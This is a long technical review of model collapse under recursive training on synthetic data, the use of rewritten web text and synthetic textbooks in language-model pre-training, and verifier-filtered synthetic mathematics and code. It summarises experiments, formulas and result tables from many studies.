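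Larger samples slow the process. A first sample of 1,000 photographs would miss the condition only about once in 23,000 attempts. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) find that the time a word lasts in a chain is roughly proportional to how many times the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 1,000 times should therefore last about 100 times as many generations as one that occurred ten times.

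Measurements such as blood pressure lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 values by maximum likelihood, the standard method, and then draws 100 new values from the curve. Maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the spread, so the expected variance falls by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations, it is 37 per cent of the original.

Real generators add errors of their own. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or its training procedure may favour some solutions over others. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of the combined process. In early collapse, the model loses information about the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

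### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured its perplexity on articles kept out of training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to an average of 34.

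The researchers then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. They repeated the process for several generations and ran the experiment five times with different random starting points. One version used only generated text after the first generation, while the other mixed in a random 10 per cent of the original data each time.

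Without real data, the later models still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. Shumailov and colleagues give the change as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with their starting average of 34. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that, in an earlier version of the study, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at about 12.5 to 50 per cent above that of the first model. With 10 per cent real data, the deterioration was minor.

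In later generations, a larger share of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, as would be expected if rare cases were being lost. But later generations also produced text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. The fifth generation after it produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original.

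The researchers' use of beam search probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search keeps several of the most probable continuations as it writes, so it favours common phrasing. It therefore selects against rare text in every generation, whereas the hospital's generators lost the rare condition through chance alone.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In both the hospital example and the first version of the OPT experiment, each generation's data replaced the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, where each new batch is added to the real data and all earlier batches. Accumulation is repeated augmentation, in the terms used for classifiers.

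They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million adjustable numbers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the earlier data, error on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When they accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic. The test was whether a chain of models could preserve the distribution it started from.)

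Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the result, so the researchers gave some models equally large training sets made up only of generated stories. These models still got worse, though more slowly. Error under replacement also rose faster at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely words more often.

A model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules gave similar results over eight generations, except that almost all the damage under replacement came in the first synthetic generation. With photographs of faces, replacement eventually made the generated faces all look alike. Accumulation kept broad differences such as gender, but the error still rose, though more slowly, and less common details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

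### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input variables. The first model learns its weights from $T$ real examples with $d$ input variables, whose labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

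The first model then labels the inputs again, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels. Under replacement, each generation keeps the previous model's error and adds another of the same size. After $n$ generations the error is

$$E_n = n\,E_1.$$

Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the training set in generation $i$. Its noise moves the weights by $1/i$ as much as before and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. The total is therefore

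$$E_n = E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

In a third case, which matches the control experiment with stories, each generation discards all earlier data but draws a larger synthetic set, $i$ times the original size in generation $i$. The error added in each generation then shrinks as $1/i$, so the total grows without limit, but slowly. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

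| Generation | Replacement | Larger, fully synthetic sets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

By generation 100, real examples make up only 1 per cent of the accumulated data. They still limit the error because the set also includes the early batches, which came from models close to the real data.

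In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) extend the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. They show that, with enough data, errors in all these models build up as they do in linear regression.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. The model must be able to represent the true relationship, and there must be far more examples than quantities to estimate. Dey and Donoho also fix the number of generations before letting the sample grow. Most importantly for rare cases, the models in these proofs do not learn to generate the inputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reuse the original inputs in every generation, and Dey and Donoho draw new ones from a fixed, known distribution. An unusual kind of patient therefore cannot disappear from the inputs, whereas it could if a model generated the patients too.

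The bound is also a multiple of the first error, which may already be large for a rare class. With 100 photographs, the hospital's estimate of a 1 per cent class has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, as large as the share itself. Accumulation keeps that error below about 1.3 points for any number of generations and keeps any real photograph of the condition in the training set. But if none of the first 100 photographs shows the condition, accumulation will not add it.

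### Models that collapse anyway

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) covers generators that learn the whole distribution when data accumulates across generations. Barzilai and Shamir proved that, under standard conditions, every model in the chain stays close to the true distribution, even as the real share of the data approaches zero. The number of examples in each generation has to grow with the number of generations, but only very slowly. The main condition is smoothness, meaning that a small change in a model's settings makes only a small change in what it generates.

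They then constructed models that collapse even though the real data stays in the training set. In the simplest case, the real values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model can also put some probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight grows. The first fit gives this region almost no weight, so the first model is excellent. However, there is a fixed chance that at least one generated value falls between 2 and 3, no matter how large the sample is. A very narrow spike centred on that value makes it extremely probable, so maximum likelihood puts the spike there and gives it far too much weight, which makes the second model badly wrong.

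This construction needs a different family of models for each sample size. A second construction uses one family for all sample sizes, and its models collapse after a number of generations that can grow arbitrarily slowly with the sample size. Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and doubt that a smooth model could fail this way. They argue that neural networks mostly meet the conditions they assume, at least approximately. The examples still show that keeping the real data is not always enough to prevent collapse, because these models learn well from real data alone and collapse only when they are also trained on the output of earlier models.

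### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of it, often more than one in the same paper. Three define collapse as a rise in average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. A fourth concerns scaling, the rate at which a model improves as its training data grows. The other four describe changes in the model's output: its variety shrinks towards zero, whole groups of examples vanish or merge, the tails of the distribution disappear, or the model produces things unlike anything in the real data.

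Because of these differences, researchers can describe the same result in opposite ways. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer would still want to know that the error had doubled.

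Schaeffer and colleagues consider the predictions of catastrophe unrealistic because many of them assume that developers delete all their data after each generation. In practice, training sets have grown. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second on 2 trillion and the third on 15 trillion. But they take the loss of tails seriously, because average error can stay stable while the tails disappear.

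Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), Xie and Hu likewise state that a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse, and that larger models tend to amplify it. These claims do not necessarily contradict the π²/6 bound, because the proof of that bound and the proof in *Strong Model Collapse* concern different generators. Barzilai and Shamir note that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse a single round of training, in which some labels come from a source that differs from the real one.

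A simple average shows why this matters. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a quantity from $n$ examples, a share $p$ of which come from a generator whose values are too high by $b$ on average. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + p^2b^2.$$

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If $\sigma$ and $b$ are both 1 and the synthetic share is 1 per cent, the second term is 0.0001. The two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. The error at 10 million is about a thousand times what it would be with real data alone.

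In the accumulation proofs, by contrast, the generator's error can shrink. Each generator learns from a pool that began with real data, and a larger real sample makes the first generator more accurate. The final error is at most 1.64 times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the samples grow. Synthetic data can therefore be safe when the generator's errors are random and shrink with more data, but even small amounts can be harmful when the errors are systematic. The satellite-image generator that rendered rivers as wide, broken patches made a systematic error, which a larger batch of its pictures would have repeated.

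### When the labels survive but the typical cases do not

A class can also deteriorate while its label stays as common as before. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on two classes, T-shirts and bags, from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. Bags made up 20 per cent of the real data. In the main comparison, each generator trained on 72 new real pictures and 56 from the previous generator, without class labels. A fixed classifier counted all the bags in the output and, separately, the typical bags, which were those it recognised at least as clearly as the median real bag.

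In some chains, the researchers added noise to the compressed codes that the generator turned into the 56 synthetic pictures. After six rounds with noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. However, typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their share in the real data, compared with 82 per cent without noise.

The noise turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier counted as bags, which raised the share of bags in the synthetic pictures by an average of 2.3 percentage points a round. It also blurred the pictures of bags, so that 67 to 76 per cent of the typical ones stopped being typical each round. Anyone who monitored only the share of bags would have missed this decline.

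Zhang, Du and Luhan counted a chain as a failure if typical bags ended at less than half their real share. The failure rate depended on the noise and the number of real pictures in each round of 128.

| New real pictures per round | Noise added | Chains that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42% |
| 72 | No | 9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35% |
| 112 | Yes | 8% |

New real data clearly helped, but the amount needed depended on what happened to the synthetic images before they were reused for training. When noise was added to the images, training sets that were more than half real still failed in about a third of the chains. The study covers one pair of classes and very small training sets, so its percentages do not carry over to large image generators. It does show that counting labels is a poor way to tell whether a rare class has survived.

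### How much real data is enough

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, *Physical Review Letters*, 2026) seems to give the most optimistic answer. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, models from a standard statistical family always collapse if they train by maximum likelihood on only their own output. Adding a single data point from outside the training loop prevents this, as does building a prior belief into the training. Moore-Colyer's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reports that the researchers next plan to test larger and more complex models.

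One outside point can matter this much because a chain that has lost all variety can never recover it from its own output, but a real example that differs from the rest restores some. Preventing total collapse is much easier than preserving a rare class, however. Suppose each of the hospital's generators trained on 99 generated pictures and one new real photograph. Once the rare condition had vanished, a real photograph would bring it back only about once in 100 generations, and there would then be a good chance of losing it again in the next sample.

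Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, find that a constant proportion of real data is enough for convergence in the setting they study. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, ask how large the proportion must be. They model a generator that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, with human and generated examples joining the training set in a constant ratio. If $\theta$ is the generator's list of probabilities, $\theta_0$ the human distribution and $\mu$ the number of human examples per generated one, the probabilities change at the rate

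$$\dot\theta = \tau(\theta) - \theta + \mu(\theta_0 - \theta) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of temperature and $\varepsilon$ is error in training. The term with $\mu$ pulls the model back towards the human distribution.

Earlier work measured the Euclidean distance between distributions, which is misleading when there are many possible outcomes. For example, two distributions that are each spread evenly over a different half of 40,000 outcomes are only 0.01 apart, even though they have no outcome in common. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance, which puts any two distributions with no shared outcomes at the maximum distance, regardless of the number of outcomes. Under this stricter measure, a guarantee requires more human data than the earlier bound implied, and the amount rises steeply with the number of outcomes.

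The new threshold is sufficient, but it can be far higher than necessary. At a temperature of 1, the generator samples from its probabilities unchanged, so $\tau(\theta)=\theta$ and the first two terms cancel. If there is also no training error, any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model back to the human distribution. Yet if the rarest outcome has a probability of 1 per cent, the theorem's condition requires more than 20,000 human examples for every generated one. The result is more useful as a warning that long lists of rare outcomes are hard to protect than as a guide to mixing data.

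At lower temperatures, a moderate amount of human data can keep a rare outcome from vanishing but may not preserve its original frequency. At a temperature of 0.5, the generator squares its probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which nearly eliminates a 1 per cent outcome from its output. Suppose there are two outcomes, with human shares of 1 and 99 per cent, and the developer mixes equal numbers of human and generated examples. According to the equation, the rare outcome settles at about 0.5 per cent, half its human share, and sampling the finished model at the low temperature reduces it further. A developer who cares about rare cases therefore has to consider how the synthetic data was sampled as well as how much of it there is. Filtering by an independent verifier can also bring in outside information, if the verifier can recognise good rare examples.

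Most of these studies train one model on its own output, whereas data from the web comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as a network, with an arrow wherever one trains on another's output. They say a model collapses if its error becomes much larger than it would be with the same amount of real data. A model can avoid this without training on real data directly, provided that every model it learns from has a path back to a stable source. But a model that learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output still collapses.

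A developer usually cannot trace how model output on the web enters training data. Wu and colleagues cite evidence of synthetic material in web content, benchmark datasets and annotations that researchers had paid people to write. Shumailov and colleagues recommend preserving the original data and continuing to collect material that models did not write, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to track generated text at scale.

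## Rewritten web text for training language models

Developers also deliberately add very large amounts of machine-written text to their training data. Trinity Large, an open language model from Arcee AI, was trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of about 20 trillion. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, put the synthetic part at more than 8 trillion tokens, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text.

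### Rewriting a page or writing a textbook

Developers make synthetic pre-training text in two main ways. In rewriting, they give a language model a real document and instruct it to put the content into another form, such as an encyclopaedia article, a dialogue or a list of questions and answers. In textbook-style generation, they give the model only a topic, some keywords or an outline, and it writes new teaching material from what it learned in training.

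In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) used both methods and published their prompts with sample outputs. One source page was a shop's description of a cooling part for the Porsche 911. The encyclopaedia-style version turned the shop's sentence fragments into full sentences and kept nearly all the facts. The question-and-answer version paired a question about the cooling area of the original part with the figure for the new one, so a rewriter can make mistakes even when the source contains the correct fact.

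One textbook sample began with a ten-chapter outline based on a web page about a baseball team's spring training. The model then wrote each chapter from the outline alone, and a finished book was about 5,000 tokens long. An outline preserves the page's topic, but most of the book's content has to come from what the model learned in training, including any errors.

### Why a new form can teach more than another copy

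A faithful rewrite adds no facts, so it is not obvious why training on one should help. Suppose a web page contains this invented sentence: "Ada Lindqvist designed the Harrow Point lighthouse, which opened in 1874 and closed in 1931." A rewriter could put it into three forms.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia article | The Harrow Point lighthouse operated from 1874 to 1931. Its designer was Ada Lindqvist. |
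| Question and answer | Who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point that closed in 1931? Ada Lindqvist. |
| Word problem | The Harrow Point lighthouse opened in 1874 and closed in 1931. For how many years did it operate? 1931 − 1874 = 57. |

A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The original sentence trains it to predict the lighthouse from the designer's name, but not the designer from the lighthouse. Models trained only on the first task often fail at the second, a weakness known as the reversal curse. More copies of the sentence would only repeat the same predictions. The encyclopaedia version reverses the order, the question has the designer as its answer, and the word problem uses the dates.

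Rewritten text has structural variety when it keeps the same facts but changes their order, form and use. Replacing "designed" with "planned" would add almost none. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models could retrieve knowledge when needed if their training text had presented it in varied forms.

Repeating the original text once, however, can work nearly as well as adding new text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares repeated text with the same amount of new text in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On a second pass, a repeated token was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as a new one. With eight passes, its value fell to about 65 per cent in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter, and to zero or less in models trained on five tokens per parameter. Rewriting is therefore most useful when a developer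 would otherwise have to repeat the same text many times.

### A thousand models on web text, rewrites and textbooks

Textbook-style generation became prominent with Microsoft's phi models. *It's All Training* (2026) recounts that phi-1.5 (2023), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models, though later phi models brought back selected web text. In 2024, the WRAP method rewrote web pages instead. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) attributes WRAP's gains to better text and to a range of styles close to those of the tests.

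Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches under the same conditions. They trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They took natural text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and did not filter it for quality. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced three kinds of synthetic text: encyclopaedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and textbooks. They tested each kind alone and in mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. They measured each model's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on 14 kinds of English text and a set of Wikipedia articles.

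Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. With large amounts of data, a model trained on one-third rewritten text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than one trained on web text alone.

That speed-up sounds larger than the difference in quality behind it. For a model of fixed size, Kang and colleagues describe the loss after training on $D$ tokens as

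$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and $B$ and $\beta$ describe how quickly the rest disappears. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3. Ten times as much text then halves the first term. If that term has already shrunk to 0.1, a mixture that lowers the loss by only 0.05 counts as a tenfold speed-up. The saving in training is real, but it is so large partly because additional web text brings such small gains by that stage.

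To find the best share of synthetic text, the researchers trained about 400 of the models on a finer range of mixtures. For encyclopaedia-style rewrites, the best share was consistently about 30 per cent. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50 per cent in small runs towards 30 per cent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale. The 30 per cent figure is approximate because the researchers list no shares between 20 and 50 per cent for this search.

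Llama 3 models of three sizes also rewrote the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one on question-and-answer text, and did worse on encyclopaedia-style text. The models trained on the rewritten text had 1 billion parameters and saw only 5 billion tokens, so the test does not rule out a benefit from large rewriters in longer runs.

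### Does textbook text cause collapse?

Kang and colleagues found no sign that training on rewritten text degraded their models at foreseeable scales. Synthetic textbooks raised the loss on many kinds of text, especially in small runs, which they describe as largely consistent with predictions of model collapse. Here "collapse" means a higher loss after one round of training on synthetic text, without repeated training on the output of earlier models.

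The contrast makes sense because each rewrite starts from a different real page, so rare subjects stay in the data as long as the rewriter keeps them. A synthetic textbook's content depends much more on what the model generating it tends to write.

However, the textbook results fit the theory less well than the comparison suggests. A systematic error in synthetic text should matter most in the largest runs, but the mixture with one-third textbooks started out worse than web text and overtook it after about 20 billion tokens. The mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse than web text. A simpler explanation is that textbooks cover too little of the language to make up most of the training data, but are useful once a model has trained on enough ordinary text.

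### The best share depends on the test

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested structural variety more directly. They rewrote web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

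| Form of the rewrites | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The original pages alone scored 11.82, and the best ordinary web dataset, DCLM, scored 13.77. An equal mix of web text and encyclopaedia-style paraphrases scored only 13.14. Restructuring a page therefore helped more than improving the style of its prose.

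Each of the four kinds of rewrite, used without any web text, trained better models than its own source pages did. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, but they measured how well models predicted ordinary writing, while Niklaus and colleagues mostly had models answer questions. Rewrites that contain questions prepare a model for such tests. The table format raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points over DCLM, but lowered scores on two tests of everyday common sense. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the similarity in format between the rewrites and the tests.

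The choice of test also explains why studies disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Niklaus and colleagues found that a share of 60 to 80 per cent worked best, about double Kang and colleagues' figure. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best share separately for each kind of test. In large training runs, it levelled off at 32 per cent for general text and 77 per cent for question answering, and reached 100 per cent for mathematics and code.

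Roberts and colleagues also counted the computation used for rewriting, which earlier studies of the best share had left out. Their rewriter had 1.7 billion parameters and, by their formula, uses about 6.8 billion operations for each token it rewrites. Training a 100-million-parameter model on that token takes 0.6 billion operations, so rewriting takes about eleven times as much computation as training. For a model with 22 billion parameters, training takes 132 billion operations per token, and rewriting adds only about 5 per cent. This is one reason the best share rises with the size of the run.

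### Can a model surpass its rewriter?

Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on 32 per cent rewritten text, using about a tenth of the computation that had gone into the rewriter. It predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources. On average it needed 0.983 bits to encode each byte of text, against 0.972 for the rewriter and 1.061 for an equally large model that trained on natural text alone. (Lower is better.)

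Some of the gain over natural text came from the rewriter's own knowledge. A third of the average improvement came from programming code, and the rewriter had been trained on much more code than the natural training text contained. On two collections of cleaned web pages, natural text alone was very slightly better.

A second experiment provides the best evidence that a model can learn more from the same text when it is rewritten in new forms, because the rewriter could add much less outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues limited the natural text to 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter of the same size as the student on those tokens. Its only other help was 1,000 example documents rewritten by a stronger model. With natural text alone, a 3-billion-parameter student began to get worse after about three passes. Adding rewrites produced a better model than any number of passes through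 the natural text, and the same held for smaller students. For the largest student, the best share of rewritten text in the training mix rose from 13 per cent when the training budget equalled three passes through the natural text to 71 per cent when it equalled 24.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses a related approach for scarce data. The training data is split into two streams, one with the real documents and one with many rewrites of each document. The developer can then repeat the rewrites more often than the originals.

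### Evidence from open models

Reports on open models show how widely developers use rewriting, but few isolate its effect. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using five prompts to rewrite web pages of medium-high quality, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens. *Physics of Language Models* cites earlier Nvidia runs that trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The model trained on Nvidia's dataset of selected and rewritten pages averaged 60.1, against 57.0 and 53.2 for models trained on the filtered collections DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, respectively. The datasets also differ in their filtering, so rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

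The developers of ELMOD, a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, took 84 billion tokens of text they had judged educationally weak and had a model rewrite them as textbooks or blog posts. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that training only on the rewrites worked about as well as training on higher-quality originals, and clearly better than training on weak text.

Rewriting helps less when the source text is already good. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports smaller benefits from better sources, and Roberts and colleagues found the same when they switched to DCLM. Kang and colleagues' unfiltered pages were therefore an unusually easy baseline for rewriting to beat. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports almost no difference. The researchers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens from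 Nvidia's collection, and the average score was 0.440 with real pages, 0.441 with question-and-answer rewrites and 0.439 with both. These runs were short and came late in training, so they are weak evidence about a model that would otherwise repeat its data many times.

*It's All Training* makes the strongest case for dropping web text altogether. It describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and written reasoning generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents.

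Niklaus and colleagues got a very different result with SYNTH, which scored 10.03 in their setup, well below DCLM's 13.77. Differences in how the two groups tested their models probably explain much of the disagreement. SYNTH contains many questions in the formats that its developers tested, and both of their comparison models scored no better than chance on a standard knowledge test, even after extra training on the test's format. Niklaus and colleagues instead had models complete a text with the answer. SYNTH's developers also concede that their models lag on tests of broad web knowledge, which 58,698 articles cannot supply.

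### Expanding a small specialist collection

A company's internal manuals may mention each fact only once, which is too rarely for a model to learn it reliably. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method for such collections. A language model first lists the entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. It then writes about how two or three of them relate in that document, and repeats this for other pairs and triplets. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so using different combinations from the list makes the texts differ.

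The researchers took 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in total, and used GPT-4 to expand them to 455 million tokens. They continued training Llama 3 8B on the expanded text and tested it on 4,609 four-option questions about the original texts.

| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No access to the books | 39.5% |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.2% |
| With a search system that retrieves passages | 60.4% |
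| With both | 62.6% |

Training on EntiGraph text gave 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval gave, even though the model had no access to the books during the test. Training on the original books left the model worse than before. Repeated paraphrasing helped, but its benefits grew so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same work, describes the value of additional paraphrases as falling quickly.

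Most of the gain must have come from the books themselves rather than from what GPT-4 already knew about them. Without access to the books, GPT-4 answered only 51.3 per cent of the questions correctly, less than the much smaller Llama model did after training.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the way EntiGraph rearranges knowledge in the source text. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a language model trained on both may still not learn how A relates to C. EntiGraph generates text that states this relation. In their mathematical model, the language model's accuracy rises until it has learned every relation that follows from a chain of stated relations. Accuracy then levels off, because more synthetic text can't add relations that don't follow from such a chain.

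### Does the generator have to match the student?

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that the usefulness of synthetic text depends on the combination of the model that writes it and the model that learns from it. They had several models write text without any prompt, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 5 million tokens from each.

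The student gained most from its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series, came second, ahead of text from the more capable but differently trained Qwen3-8B. Text from Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B came last and often did harm. A LLaMA student did no better on Qwen text than on its own, and did worse on two tests, so the ranking was not simply due to Qwen text being better. At one setting, the Qwen student found its own text and LLaMA's almost equally predictable, but only its own text improved its reasoning, so predictability did not explain the ranking either.

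Kang and colleagues' results don't fit this ranking easily. Their student models began with random parameters, so they had no earlier training for the synthetic text to match. Rewrites from an unrelated Mistral model still sped up their training, which means shared ancestry is not necessary for rewrites to help in pre-training. Shared ancestry also cannot explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama rewriter did better than the 70-billion-parameter one, because both belong to the same family.

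Niklaus and colleagues ran a broader test, with rewriters from six model families. Their student models were also newly trained, but used the architecture of a Qwen model. Students trained on text from Qwen 3 nevertheless had the lowest average score, 14.49, while those trained on text from SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, had the highest, 16.55. SmolLM2 had been trained on rewriting tasks, and its output was more varied. Of 10,000 mathematical rewrites by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same heading. SmolLM2 followed the required format less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68 per cent of its problems had complete solutions, compared with all of Qwen 3's. Variety, a property of the text itself, seems to have mattered more than following the format.

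The best choice of rewriter may still depend somewhat on the student. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, the two smaller students did best with text from a 1-billion-parameter rewriter, and the two larger ones with text from a 12-billion-parameter rewriter. But the advantages were only 0.2 to 0.6 points, and random variation between runs was up to about 0.5 points. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a different way to match the two, by rewarding the rewriter for text that is well written, faithful to its source and useful for what the current student has yet to learn.

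Alemohammad and colleagues' claim is therefore best read as applying to models that have already finished pre-training. They suggest that fine-tuning on such text strengthens abilities the student already has, and an untrained model has none. Safety training also starts from a pre-trained model, so the match between generator and student may matter more there than in pre-training.

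## Synthetic mathematics and code checked by machine

Synthetic mathematics and code are easier to check than rewritten web pages. A model that rewrites a page can introduce a mistake that goes unnoticed, because no program can reliably determine whether a paragraph is true. With mathematics and code, a developer can compare a final answer with a known one, run a program on a set of tests, or give a formal proof to a proof checker. These checks, called verifiers, don't rely on the model's assessment of its own output, so they can supply information that the model lacks.

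### Generate, check, keep and train

Suppose a training set contains this problem, written by a person: "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" A person also supplied the answer, 26. A language model writes eight solutions with working, and a program discards those that don't end in 26. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. The new model then tries all the problems again, including those it failed before.

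For code, tests replace the known answer. If the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, a test might check that the program returns 5 for the list 3, 9, 5. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number passes this test, but for the list 9, 9, 5 it returns 9 instead of 5. Unless a test repeats the largest number, the faulty program will be added to the training set.

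A machine check helps because a model can often produce a good answer but rank a worse one above it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. When the model kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, its top-ranked answer was within 1 per cent of the truth for 19.2 per cent of matrices, but at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4 per cent.

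### How much of what passes is right

Suppose 30 per cent of a model's solutions are right, and the verifier passes 95 per cent of right solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it keeps 285 of the 300 right ones and 35 of the 700 wrong ones, so 285 out of 320, or 89 per cent, of what it keeps is right. In general, if $p$ is the share of solutions that are right, $t$ the share of right ones that pass and $f$ the share of wrong ones that pass, then

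$$\text{share right after filtering} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

The table keeps $t$ at 95 per cent and makes the verifier worse at rejecting wrong solutions.

| Wrong solutions that pass | Kept solutions that are right, if 30% were right before | The same, if 3% were right before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 89% | 37% |
| 10% | 80% | 23% |
| 20% | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | 45% | 6% |
| 95% | 30% | 3% |

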